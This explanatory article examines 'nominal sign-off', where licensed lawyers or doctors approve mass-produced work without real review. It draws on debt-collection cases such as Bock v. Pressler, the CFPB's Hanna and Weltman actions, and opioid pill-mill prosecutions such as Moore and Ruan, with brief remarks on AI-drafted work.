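# Nominal sign-off by licensed professionals on high-volume work, and what it implies for AI

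## What a licensed signature is for, and how sign-off works at volume

Nominal sign-off is approval by a licensed professional who did not exercise the judgment that the approval implies. It can happen when a law requires a doctor, lawyer or other professional to approve a document before it takes effect, and someone else produces those documents in bulk. In the United States, a lawyer who represents a client must sign the lawsuit, a licensed prescriber must sign the prescription, and insurers often won't pay for a knee brace or a genetic test without a practitioner's order. Clerks, marketers and software can do almost all the work before the signature, so the professional may do very little. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, a federal trial judge, McNulty (2014), found that a debt collection lawyer had spent about four seconds on a lawsuit that he approved.

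### Licenses and the work they reserve

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) defines a license as a credential from a government agency that gives its holder legal authority to work in an occupation. A certification comes from a non-governmental body and attests only to knowledge or skill. Roughly 22 percent of employed Americans hold a license, up from an estimated 5 percent in the 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis figures in CLEAR's *New research shows fewer new professions being licensed*. The share has barely moved since about 2016, and states almost never abolish a license.

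The usual argument for licensing is that customers cannot judge the work. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call legal services "credence goods", meaning that a client has trouble assessing their quality even after the case is over. Patients have much the same trouble judging a prescription. So the state examines practitioners in advance and forbids everyone else to do the work. Laws against the unauthorized practice of law bar unlicensed people from applying legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances, and in some states breaking them is a felony. Curl and colleagues think these rules also make basic help more expensive than it needs to be.

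A business that works in bulk may hire unlicensed staff to find customers, collect facts and fill in forms, but it cannot release the product until a licensed person approves it. All of its revenue depends on that approval, so it has a strong reason to make approval fast and cheap.

### Three jobs for one signature

People usually think of a required signature as a way to make a qualified person look at the case and exercise judgment. Scalia (1989), writing for the Supreme Court in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, gave a clear American statement of this purpose. The case concerned Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs the papers that lawyers file in federal court. Under the rule's wording at the time, a signature certified that the signer had read the paper and believed, after reasonable inquiry, that it was well grounded in fact and law. The Court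 held that the signing lawyer could not leave this to a trusted subordinate or a partner. By signing, a lawyer represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment."

A signature also makes someone answerable. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in the same case, pointed out that it gives the court one named person who can answer questions about a paper, perhaps years after the filing. That person is also a target for penalties. The trial judge in *Pavelic* had imposed a $100,000 sanction over a forgery claim that had no basis in fact and that counsel had not properly investigated, and the justices disagreed about where such a penalty should fall. Scalia thought that a lawyer who knew he alone would pay would take more care. Marshall thought that a firm at risk of paying would watch its lawyers better. (The rule has a different wording since 1993, so the case is no guide to who pays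 today, but the disagreement about incentives is still a live one.)

A person can be held answerable for a signature without having a license. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a client who signs a court paper takes on the same personal duty as a lawyer to certify that it is true and reasonable. A legislature that only wanted someone to blame could accept a company director's signature, so if it insists on a doctor or a lawyer, it presumably wants that person's expertise.

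The remaining function of a required signature is to limit volume, though this is probably more often a side effect than a stated purpose. A professional can read only so many files in a day, and each reading costs money, so the requirement limits how many lawsuits or prescriptions a business can release. Curl and colleagues describe the same limit for AI in law, where the speed of judges, lawyers and clients caps how much AI can accelerate legal work unless people give up their part in it. The limit holds only if the signer reads the files, because a lawyer who merely approves them can get through hundreds of lawsuits a day.

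A signature can do one of these jobs without doing the rest, and the important case is when somebody is answerable although nobody judged the matter. A court can sanction the lawyer who signed an unread complaint, and a licensing board can discipline the doctor who signed an unread refill, but neither penalty gives the person affected the judgment that was missing. In theory the threat of a penalty makes signers read before they sign, but that depends on how often anyone checks. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices consumer lending and debt collection, took action against Pressler & Pressler, the law firm in the four-second case. It found that the firm had won the vast majority of its lawsuits by default, because the people it sued did not defend themselves. In a default nobody on the other side tests what the lawyer signed, so a signer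 can be fully answerable in principle while facing little risk of a penalty.

### From intake to release

High-volume sign-off tends to follow much the same sequence in law and medicine, starting with intake by someone who holds no license. At Pressler & Pressler, most accounts arrived as a spreadsheet or text file of summary data with no supporting documents, according to the consent order quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces consent orders with debt collection law firm* (2016). In telemedicine, the intake may be a web form or a call center. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) issued a fraud alert about telemedicine companies in July 2022. The extract in the Michigan State Medical Society (MSMS) article *Office of Inspector General Issues Special Fraud Alert* lists several warning signs, including that the company recruited the patients through call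 centers, health fairs or social media advertising.

Staff or software then put the data into a template to produce a finished document, such as a complaint with the debtor's name and balance in it or an order for a particular brace. Often somebody has made the substantive choice by this point. The CFPB found that Pressler & Pressler used an automated system and non-lawyer staff to decide whom to sue. Another warning sign in the telemedicine alert, as MSMS reproduces it, is a practitioner who has too little contact with or information from the patient to assess whether the item is medically necessary. Such a practitioner can hardly have chosen the item on medical grounds.

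The finished documents go into a review queue, where the signer opens and approves them one after another. The errors a signer can catch depend on what the screen shows. If it shows the draft beside a summary of the data used to fill it in, the signer can spot a mismatch between the two but not a debt that was never owed, because the same false figure will appear in both. To check the data itself, the signer has to leave the queue and ask for documents.

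The professional approves an item with a click or a couple of keystrokes. The software's logs usually record review time, the time between opening an item and approving it, which is how the four seconds in New Jersey came to light. The approved document then goes immediately to a court, a pharmacy, a hospital or an insurer. A recipient who relies on the signature will not usually repeat the review it stands for.

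### Who pays the signer, and what a refusal costs

The business that prepared the documents usually pays the signer. Most professional employment works this way, and it need not be corrupting. The details of the arrangement matter more, especially what happens when the signer refuses to sign.

The crudest arrangement pays the professional for each approved item, so a refusal earns nothing. The 2022 fraud alert describes a better disguised version, in which a telemedicine company pays by the volume of items ordered but tells the practitioner that the payment is for the number of records reviewed. Actually paying per record reviewed would not favor approval over refusal, but it would still reward speed. A salary removes both incentives unless the employer sets a daily target or stops renewing the contracts of people who refuse too often.

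Professionals who refuse to sign can lose their jobs. At Done, an online company that prescribed stimulants by subscription, prescribers signed Adderall refills based on an automatically generated message that the patient wanted one. The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) summarizes trial evidence showing that the company paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds, and that it fired or declined to hire clinicians who would not take part.

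Owners can want the queue cleared even when they are licensed professionals themselves. Most US states require law firms to be owned by lawyers, as Curl and colleagues explain, and Pressler & Pressler was such a firm. The CFPB's order named two of its partners, both of whom had taken part in its litigation practices.

### What the staffing gives away

Even without opening a log, simple arithmetic is enough to work out which kind of review is possible. Suppose a company receives 400 refill requests a day and pays its doctors $150 an hour for eight-hour days.

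| Time per item | Total for 400 items | Doctors needed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1, part-time | $500 |
| 72 seconds | 8 hours | 1 | $1,200 |
| 2 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes | 2 | $2,000 |
| 10 minutes | about 67 hours | 9 | $10,000 |

If the company employs one doctor, the average review cannot exceed 72 seconds, regardless of its written policy. Anyone who knows the daily volume and the number of doctors can calculate this limit on the day the company opens.

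Not every item needs ten minutes. Suppose 360 of the requests are routine and take 30 seconds each, while 40 raise a real question and take ten minutes each. The total is 9 hours 40 minutes, which two doctors can manage comfortably. This is the most reasonable defense of fast queues, but it moves the problem to the sorting. Whoever decides that a request is routine has made a good part of the medical judgment, and if software or a clerk does the sorting, the doctor sees only the label.

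Comparing a firm's caseload with its lawyers' available hours can show that careful review was impossible, but not that it took place. American Banker's *CFPB charges debt collection firm over robo lawsuits* noted that Pressler & Pressler's website listed 19 attorneys and more than 280 employees, and that the firm had filed "hundreds of thousands" of lawsuits between 2009 and 2014. If that means 200,000 lawsuits, spending ten minutes on each would take about 5,600 hours a year, or three full-time lawyers. For 600,000 lawsuits, it would take about eight. Assuming its headcount was similar in those years, the firm seems to have had enough lawyers for ten-minute reviews. But the CFPB found that they generally spent less than a few minutes, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. McNulty found that a single lawyer handled all the collection complaints for the New Jersey courts. It is therefore more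 useful to ask how many hours a firm assigns to review, since its total roster may look adequate even when those hours are not.

### Forgery, delegation and fast work

Unlike a forgery, a nominal sign-off is signed intentionally by the person named, but it gives a false impression of how that person reached the decision. Passwords and electronic signature certificates protect well against forgery but don't prevent nominal sign-off, because they confirm only that the right person clicked.

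Delegation isn't the problem either, since lawyers and doctors have always had assistants. McNulty saw "nothing wrong" with a process that consisted almost entirely of automation and non-lawyer staff. He quoted an earlier appeals court decision, *Avila v. Rubin* (1996), under which a lawyer's letter implies that a real lawyer "directly controlled or supervised the process" and reached a considered professional judgment about the debtor. Delegation can meet a standard like that if the professional sets the criteria, takes the doubtful cases and has the power to stop an item. How much the professional may delegate depends on what the particular signature certifies. Scalia read Rule 11 as requiring the final judgment to be the signer's own, however good the staff.

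Quick but competent review is harder to distinguish from nominal sign-off, because the two look the same from outside. A doctor who has treated someone for ten years may renew a blood pressure drug in 20 seconds and do it well, because the doctor already knows the patient. McNulty accepted that the four seconds might have counted for less if there had been evidence that the lawyer knew the contents of the card agreement, or the debt's chain of sales, from some other source. There was none, and nobody at the firm had looked at either document. (The court ruled for the debtor again in 2017 after an appeal, as insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff* recounts.) A short review time is therefore evidence of nominal sign-off, but doesn't define it. The evidence is strongest when the signer had no earlier contact with the case and the screen lacked the facts needed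 for the decision.

A signature can mislead even when the document contains no errors. Pressler & Pressler objected that the statements in its complaint were not false. McNulty called this a red herring because the misrepresentation was the implied claim that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. The firm also argued that consumer debt cases are simple enough for forms and computers. That may be true of many of them, which would be a reason to ask the legislature to drop the signature requirement for simple cases, but an unread complaint still hasn't been reviewed. According to the CFPB, neither the firm nor its debt-buying client New Century had verified that the debts in their lawsuits were owed, so they were in a poor position to say how simple the cases were.

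For each profession, the question is whether the licensing requirement preserves a qualified person's judgment or only attaches a name to work that others have already finished. The question is the same whether a clerk, a call center or an AI system prepared the draft, but AI reduces the work of preparing another draft for signature much more than the work of reading one.

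## Lawyers who sign mass-produced debt collection suits

When a credit card customer stops paying, the bank often sells the account to a debt buyer, a company that buys defaulted debts cheaply and tries to collect them. If letters and calls fail, the debt buyer can hire a law firm to sue. Some of these firms file tens of thousands of suits a year. Debtors and regulators have taken the firms to court and obtained their software logs, so the way their lawyers approve suits is unusually well documented.

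### One account's route to court

In September 2011 the debt buyer Midland Funding sent Pressler & Pressler a claim for $8,021.57 against Daniel Bock, a credit card customer in New Jersey. McNulty's 2014 opinion describes what happened to the claim next, and the two sides agreed on nearly all of those facts.

Midland sent only Bock's name, address and social security number, the balance, the interest rate, other charges, and the dates of recent payments and billing cycles. A department with no lawyers checked that nothing was missing. Two automated checks, known in the trade as "scrubs," followed. An outside vendor's software screened out anyone who was dead, bankrupt or without a verifiable address, and a program in the firm's own system looked for signs that the debtor had paid or had hired a lawyer. The software then merged the data into a form letter on the firm's letterhead, which the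 firm mailed on September 15. The letter included a disclaimer that no attorney had yet personally reviewed the account.

Bock did not reply. The firm normally waited 35 days and then passed the file to its "Approve for Suit" department, whose staff were not lawyers either. They checked whether the deadline for suing had passed and whether the claim met the client's restrictions. Another team of non-lawyers confirmed that Bock lived in the right county, filled in a standard one-page complaint and put it in the review queue of Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey complaints. By the calendar, the 35 days ran out on October 20, and Gulko approved the complaint that day.

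One of his two monitors displayed the complaint, and the other showed a summary of the client's data with any warnings that staff or software had attached. He consulted nothing else unless something looked unusual or incomplete. If the complaint matched the summary, he typed "GD," for "good," which added his electronic signature and sent the complaint to the filing department. He usually handled 300 to 400 complaints a day and sometimes as many as 1,000. On October 20 he approved 663 and rejected ten.

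Reviewing 673 complaints in an eight-hour day allows about 43 seconds for each. According to the log, Bock's file was open for four seconds. The ten rejections suggest that Gulko did some checking, and four seconds may well be enough to see whether two names and two dollar amounts match. It was apparently not enough to fix the complaint's first sentence, where a flaw in the template made the bank that had issued the card look like a defendant. Bock also could not have learned from the complaint that the debt came from a MasterCard account.

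Most suits of this kind end in a default judgment, which lets the creditor pursue wages or bank accounts without proving its case at trial. A 2020 report by the Pew Charitable Trusts, *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts*, put the share at more than 70 percent in the places where it could find data. Bock, however, filed an answer asking for evidence of the debt, and on the day set for trial he settled for $3,000, a little over a third of the claim. McNulty's opinion nonetheless begins by stating that Bock had run up charges on the card and owed the bank money.

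### A lawyer's name as a factual claim

While the collection suit was pending, Bock sued Pressler & Pressler in federal court under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act. Section 1692e of that law forbids debt collectors from using "any false, deceptive, or misleading representation" in collecting a debt. One example it lists is falsely implying that a communication comes from an attorney. Courts judge such representations from the viewpoint of the "least sophisticated debtor," someone trusting and uninformed but capable of basic reasoning.

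Courts developed the rule of meaningful attorney involvement from this text. Under the rule, a lawyer's name on a collection letter or lawsuit must reflect that lawyer's own professional review. The Act does not require lawyers to review debts, and a collection agency can send letters in its own name without involving a lawyer. Sending a letter under the name of a lawyer who has not considered it does violate the Act, because debtors take a lawyer's letter more seriously.

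*Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), from the federal appeals court for New York and neighboring states, is the leading case. It began with a $9.42 debt to a magazine publisher. A collection agency sent about a million letters a year for the publisher, on the letterhead of the agency's general counsel and with a facsimile of his signature. He had approved the wording and the computerized procedure but saw neither the debtors' files nor the individual letters. The court held that a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about how to handle the particular debtor's case. By that standard, mass-produced letters with a lawyer's signature will almost always be misleading.

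The lawyer in *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002) did more than that. His firm ran the creditor's data through software checks, and he looked over nearly all of the printouts himself, for perhaps a few seconds each. The appeals court in Chicago still found a violation. He had checked the data for errors, which the court called "ministerial" work, meaning that it takes no professional judgment. He had not chosen which debtors would get a letter or assessed for himself whether any debt was valid and overdue. Gulko's review of complaints nine years later was very similar.

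Some firms tried to avoid the problem with a disclaimer. In *Lesher v. Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay* (2011), the letter was on law firm stationery, and a notice on the back said no attorney had reviewed the account. The federal appeals court that covers New Jersey held that the notice did not correct the false impression given by the front. McNulty compared a letter of this kind to Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe." He thought the disclaimer on Pressler & Pressler's letter to Bock was doubtful for the same reason, but Bock had not sued over the letter.

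### What McNulty held

Bock's claim was about the complaint, while nearly all of the earlier cases concerned letters. McNulty declined to treat the two differently because the words of the Act are broad enough to cover a complaint, and because the Supreme Court, in *Heintz v. Jenkins* (1995), had already refused to exempt lawyers' litigation work from it. He called the policy arguments for a distinction "by no means frivolous," and they are sensible. Once a creditor files suit, a judge is in charge, court rules govern the lawyers, and a debtor with a good defense can raise it.

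Besides the statutory text, there is a more practical answer: court rules catch a baseless complaint mainly when somebody objects to it, and many defendants default. Professional discipline had not filled the gap either. New Jersey's legal ethics committees had held that a lawyer who sends collection letters on firm letterhead without reviewing the file is practicing incompetently and with gross negligence, but a debtor's lawsuit in federal court revealed the four-second review.

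To decide what a signed complaint implies, McNulty turned to New Jersey's version of Rule 11, the federal rule on signing court papers. He held that a signed complaint is misleading if the lawyer has not:

1. drafted it or carefully reviewed it, and
2. made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient for a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support the claims.

Gulko had done neither. The complaint's first allegation, that Midland now owned the account, rested on one of the two documents the firm had not read. The other, the card agreement, would have shown which state's law applied and whether the suit belonged in that court. The firm replied that the rule lets a lawyer make allegations for which evidence is likely to turn up. McNulty pointed out that the lawyer must specifically identify such allegations in the complaint, which Gulko had not done, and must first have made an inquiry.

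The firm put more weight on its system, arguing that debt collection was a competitive business and that its standardized method was its "secret sauce." This argument has some merit, since software that searches bankruptcy records will probably find more bankrupt debtors than a lawyer who is on his six-hundredth complaint of the day. But the scrubs did not examine the contract or the sale of the debt, so they could not replace the inquiry that the signature implied. The argument would be stronger for software that reads those documents, as AI models now can, though some judges would still reject it. In *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), the only earlier decision McNulty found that dealt fully with lawyers' review of a complaint, a New York federal judge held that even another lawyer's review of the file could not replace the signer's own.

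### The appeal and the question of injury

Pressler & Pressler appealed, and the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission filed a joint brief supporting Bock. The agencies argued that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard," according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015).

The appeals court never decided that question. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that a person cannot sue in federal court over a violation of a statute without having suffered a concrete injury. In July 2016 the appeals court vacated Bock's judgment and told McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered one.

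McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that Bock had suffered a concrete injury. McNulty borrowed a hypothetical from a Texas case about a law that requires building managers to warn occupants of a fire by loudspeaker. A manager who warns an occupant in person instead has broken only a procedure. But if an occupant gets no warning and escapes unharmed after smelling smoke, the manager has still denied that person what the law was meant to secure. McNulty reasoned that a person subjected to deceptive debt collection is likewise denied what the law was meant to secure, and he re-entered the judgment.

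Bock received $1,000, a sum the parties had agreed on. It was the most the Act allows an individual beyond any actual losses, and a third of what he had paid to settle the debt. The four-second ruling stands as one trial judge's decision, so other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### The Hanna and Pressler orders

Unlike a single debtor, a government agency can examine a firm's whole output. In July 2014, two weeks after McNulty's first decision, the CFPB sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia firm that did only debt collection litigation. The agency alleged that Hanna had filed more than 350,000 suits in Georgia between 2009 and 2013. The complaint described a staff of between eight and 16 attorneys and hundreds of other employees, according to *CFPB Settles with Debt Collection Mill*, by the law firm BakerHostetler. One attorney allegedly signed over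 130,000 suits in two years. At 250 working days a year, that is 260 a day, or less than two minutes each even if the lawyer had no other duties.

The same complaint contains some evidence on whether consumer debts are too simple to need a lawyer's attention. According to the CFPB, Hanna had dropped more than 40,000 of its Georgia suits since 2009, a substantial number of them after the debtor challenged the suit. The agency believed Hanna often did so because it could not support its claims. This remained an allegation, and firms also drop suits for other reasons, such as payment. But if the agency was even partly right, many of the cases looked simple only because the debtors had not defended them.

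In July 2015, the court refused Hanna's request to dismiss the case. According to the CFPB's summary of the ruling, the court held that lawyers must meaningfully review the facts of a suit before filing it. The firm then settled for a $3.1 million penalty without admitting the allegations. Its officials told American Banker, in *Hanna & Associates Agrees to End Collection Lawsuit Mill Case*, that they wanted to end the expense and uncertainty of the litigation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia entered the settlement terms as an order in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2016). Those terms are far more specific than anything in the case law, as a comparison with Bock's complaint shows.

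| Point to check | Pressler & Pressler in Bock's case, 2011 | Hanna's duties under the 2016 order |
|---|---|---|
| Amount owed | The lawyer compared the complaint with the client's data | The lawyer must review the creditor's own records of the account |
| Card agreement | Nobody read it | The lawyer must review the terms if the suit alleges breach of contract |
| Ownership of a purchased debt | Nobody checked it | The firm must hold authenticated papers for every sale, each referring to this particular debt |
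| Time limit, bankruptcy, address | Staff and software checked, and the lawyer saw any warnings | The lawyer must confirm each point by a method with a reliable track record |
| Record of the review | Software logged how long the file was open | Software must record that the lawyer opened the file, and the lawyer must certify compliance |

The order divides the work sensibly. Software can keep finding bankrupt debtors if it does that well, while the lawyer has to look at the documents behind the claim. The firm must also possess the papers for each sale of the debt, but the lawyer does not have to read them personally, and the order sets no minimum review time or daily limit. A lawyer could open a file, glance at a statement and certify the claim, so how well such terms work depends on whether anyone checks the lawyer's review.

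In April 2016 the CFPB issued a similar order against Pressler & Pressler, with a $1 million penalty for the firm and two of its partners and $1.5 million for its client New Century. The firm had to obtain and review account-level documents before suing and keep an electronic record that it followed the procedure. According to Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer*, the firm and New Century must also put account information in the court file before they obtain a final judgment against someone who has not responded, which gives the judge something to review. The terms the CFPB announced include no refunds for people the firm had already sued.

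The penalties were small relative to the number of suits. Hanna's penalty came to less than $9 for each of the 350,000 Georgia suits. The ABA Journal put the number of Pressler and New Century cases at half a million, which makes the law firm's share $2 a suit. A ten-minute review by a lawyer who costs the firm $60 an hour would cost $10. On those figures, a firm spent less by skipping the reviews and later paying the penalty, leaving aside its legal bills and the cost of complying afterwards.

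The orders may have affected other firms more than the sums suggest. Smith Debnam's *CFPB Penalizes Yet Another Debt Collection Law Firm* noted that the Pressler order bound only that firm but contained guidance for every firm that collects consumer debts. By May 2017, the trade publication insideARM reported that collection attorneys everywhere had read the two settlements and that practices had already changed. It gave no figures, and a trade publication has some interest in presenting the problem as solved.

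A commentary on JD Supra objected on principle that the CFPB was going beyond lawyers' communications with consumers and regulating their professional judgment, by prescribing which documents a lawyer must review before filing. States have traditionally regulated lawyers, so this is a fair point about who should write the rules. It is a weaker defense of the lawyers' reviews, because New Jersey's own rule on signing court papers already required a reasonable inquiry.

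### Affidavits and foreclosure robo-signing

Both orders also restricted affidavits, the sworn statements that creditors use to prove a debt. In Hanna's case, the CFPB alleged that some of the people who signed them could not have known the facts they swore to. Mortgage companies had caused a national scandal with the same practice, known as robo-signing. In 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he had signed roughly 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without personally checking their contents. Five large mortgage companies agreed in 2012 to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Robo-signing resembles nominal sign-off in its speed and volume, but most signers worked for banks or their contractors and had no professional license. They signed as witnesses, and their affidavits were false because they claimed knowledge they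 did not have. A lawyer who signs an unread complaint is instead claiming to have exercised professional judgment.

### Weltman and involvement through design

In April 2017 the CFPB brought a third case, this time over demand letters, and lost. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm with a large collection agency inside it, had sent 4.2 million of these letters in a little over six years. Each had the firm's name above "Attorneys at Law" on the letterhead and was signed with the firm's name. The firm conceded that its lawyers did not review each account and formed no professional judgment about whether a debt was valid before the letter went out.

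Nugent (2018), in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.*, found that the firm's lawyers were "meaningfully and substantially involved." They had vetted the clients, obtained warranties that the debts were valid and examined samples of account documents. They had also written the letter templates, set the criteria for the software checks, trained the staff and audited the work. An advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind the judge, found that the letters contained something false or misleading but that the CFPB had not proved a lack of attorney involvement. Nugent accepted only the second finding.

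The decision is hard to reconcile with *Nielsen*, where the lawyer lost because he had not assessed any individual debt. *Clomon* also involved a lawyer who had approved the template and the procedure. Nugent, sitting in Ohio, did not have to follow either court. The facts also differed, since no individual lawyer signed Weltman's letters, the letters did not mention legal action, and Weltman's lawyers had put much more work into the system than the lawyer in *Clomon* had. Weltman also required a lawyer to review the account before any lawsuit, so the case gives little support to a firm that sues the way Pressler & Pressler did.

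The CFPB's evidence was part of the problem. Its expert, a marketing professor, had shown the letter to members of the public, and 40 percent thought that a lawyer had reviewed the account. When he replaced "attorneys at law" with "collection services," 20 percent still thought so. He had not asked what people meant by "reviewed." He had also left the interviews and programming to others. He testified that he was "meaningfully involved" in the survey because they had worked under his guidance, which was much the same argument that Weltman's lawyers were making about the letters.

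Nugent added that the CFPB would have lost anyway, because it had no evidence that a lawyer's name affected anyone's decision to pay. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, since he had described training manuals in which the firm told staff that some consumers may have prioritized the debts it was collecting because a law firm is better placed to sue.

The case also embarrassed the CFPB. Richard Cordray, its director when it sued, had earlier hired the same firm to collect state debts when he was Ohio's attorney general, and had required it to use the words "Attorney at Law" in its letters. Weltman (2019), the firm's managing shareholder, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Cordray had testified in a deposition that he was "not sure what the state of the law is now." Weltman was not a neutral witness, but the law was in fact unsettled.

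### A standard without a minimum

The courts have been much clearer about what review is inadequate than about how much is enough. In an earlier round of *Miller*, the appeals court declined to set a minimum level of review. The trial judge who then heard the case required lawyers to read at least the card agreement and the client's own file on the debtor. McNulty chose a more general rule and left the details to later cases, and Nugent wrote that there is "no specific test." A careful firm could reasonably complain that it had to guess how much review was required. That complaint is weaker coming from a firm whose lawyer spent four seconds on a file and looked at no documents, since that would fail any of these standards except possibly Nugent's, which concerned letters.

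In May 2019 the CFPB proposed a regulation with a safe harbor that would protect collection lawyers from claims of this kind over court filings. To qualify, a lawyer would have to personally draft or review the document, personally review the information supporting it, and conclude that its claims had a basis in law and evidence. This was close to McNulty's rule and did not specify a minimum review time or particular documents to review. The CFPB left the safe harbor out of the final rule in 2020, so the case law and the two settlements remain the main guides.

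Federal enforcement weakened sharply in 2025. In February, the CFPB's acting leadership ordered staff to stop most of their work. In an April memo, its chief legal officer called for halving the number of company examinations and leaving more enforcement to the states, but kept debt collection as a priority. Debtors can still sue under the Act themselves. But in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court made concrete injury harder to show, so a debtor who brought Bock's case now might fail on that question, which delayed his case for nearly a year.

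## Opioid pill mills and the legal test of a prescriber's judgment

A pill mill is a clinic that sells prescriptions for addictive drugs, usually opioid painkillers such as oxycodone, while posing as an ordinary medical practice. It needs a doctor with a state license and a federal registration to prescribe controlled substances, but other people can do almost everything else. Its customers usually want the prescription, so few of them complain that the doctor barely looked at them, whereas someone sued over a debt has a reason to object.

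### Two clinics

In the early 1970s, a Washington, D.C., doctor named Moore prescribed methadone, an opioid used to treat heroin addiction. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Moore* (1975), three local pharmacies filled 11,169 of his prescriptions, for some 800,000 tablets, in about five and a half months. He wrote more than 100 prescriptions a day on 54 days.

At 100 patients a day, a doctor working eight hours has nearly five minutes for each, far more than the four seconds spent on Bock's file, but Moore did little with the time. On a first visit he typically looked for needle marks and ordered a urine test, but he regularly ignored the results. On later visits he didn't examine patients and prescribed whatever quantity they asked for. One patient went from taking two or three pills a day to more than 30. Moore charged according to the number of pills, from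 $15 for 50 to $50 for 150, and took in at least $260,000.

Shakeel Kahn ran pain clinics in Arizona and Wyoming four decades later. The appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Kahn* (Federico, 2026) describes "cookie-cutter" prescriptions sold for a flat "office visit" fee. In Wyoming, $500 bought a month's supply of 240 oxycodone tablets. The daily dose was equivalent to 270 milligrams of morphine, while federal guidelines recommended that doctors avoid exceeding 90. Kahn often wrote prescriptions without examining or even seeing the patient. When he was out of town, his wife, brother and others sometimes handed out the prescriptions and collected the money. At least three patients brought in new customers and paid for those customers' prescriptions, and Kahn sometimes haggled with them over the price. The charges put his total at 2.2 million pills, according to K2 Radio's *Supreme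 Court rules in favor of former Casper Doctor*. One patient, Jessica Burch, died after crushing and snorting oxycodone that he had prescribed.

At some other clinics, the doctor signs blank prescriptions in advance, and staff fill in the patient's name and the drug. Either way, hundreds of people can get drugs under the registration of one doctor who hardly knows them.

### What makes a prescription valid

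The legal test comes from a federal regulation, 21 C.F.R. 1306.04, and eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* (1971) gives its current text. A prescription for a controlled substance is valid only if the practitioner issues it for a "legitimate medical purpose" while "acting in the usual course of his professional practice." Roughly, the first condition concerns the patient's need, and the second concerns how the doctor reached the decision. On a plain reading, a patient in real pain can still receive an invalid prescription if the doctor exercised no medical judgment.

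The regulation does not set a minimum visit length or a maximum dose, and it does not mention a physical examination (a separate law covers examinations for online prescribing). But an order that fails the test does not count as a prescription, so the doctor can face prosecution under section 841 of the Controlled Substances Act, which also applies to street dealers. That section makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" distribute a controlled substance "except as authorized."

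Moore argued that his registration was all the authorization he needed. An appeals court agreed that registered doctors could face only the Act's lighter penalties, which Congress had written for people inside the legal drug trade. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that registration authorizes a doctor to act only as a physician and that Moore had in practice acted as a large-scale "pusher."

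He had also claimed to be testing a new treatment, giving patients so much methadone that heroin would have no effect. The jury didn't believe him, but this kind of defense troubled at least one justice. Justice Potter Stewart remarked at oral argument that most medical breakthroughs came from people who departed from convention, as quoted in a later defense filing (Chapman, 2021, *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*). The Court answered that Congress wanted doctors to have reasonable discretion, within limits. It did not say what should happen to a doctor who exceeds those limits while sincerely believing that he is practicing medicine.

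### Ruan and the doctor's state of mind

The Court took up that question in Kahn's case and that of Xiulu Ruan, who ran a pain clinic in Mobile, Alabama, with John Patrick Couch. The judge at Ruan and Couch's trial told the jury that a prescription was lawful if the doctor wrote it in good faith and in line with generally accepted medical standards. Under that instruction, the jury could convict a doctor who honestly but wrongly thought he met those standards.

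In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that "knowingly or intentionally" also applies to the words "except as authorized." Once a doctor produces some evidence of authorization, such as a registration and a prescription, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorized. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that authorization separates a doctor's innocent act from a serious crime, and that the regulation's wording is vague. He also reasoned that a weaker requirement could deter doctors from lawful prescribing that is close to the line.

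The government had proposed a compromise requiring doctors to make an objectively honest effort to follow professional standards. The majority rejected it because guilt would then depend on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor would have thought. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and in large part by Amy Coney Barrett, also found the convictions defective, but he relied on a "good faith" standard that he found in the Act, as Larkin's law review article *Ruan v. United States* (2023) explains.

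Prosecutors worried that corrupt doctors would now escape conviction by claiming to hold eccentric beliefs about medicine. The majority answered that juries can infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence, and that the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the less likely jurors are to accept it.

All three doctors ended up with the same prison terms as before. On remand, the Eleventh Circuit threw out Ruan's and Couch's convictions for unlawful prescribing because the jury might have believed that they thought they were acting properly (*United States v. Ruan*, 2023). The court upheld their conspiracy convictions because that charge had required the jury to find that they knew the plan was unlawful. It also upheld fraud convictions based partly on the clinic billing insurers for nurse practitioners' visits as if Couch had conducted them. In 2024 the trial judge again sentenced Ruan to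 21 years and Couch to 20 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Alabama, *Former Mobile Pain Management Doctors Xiulu Ruan And John Patrick Couch Resentenced*, 2024).

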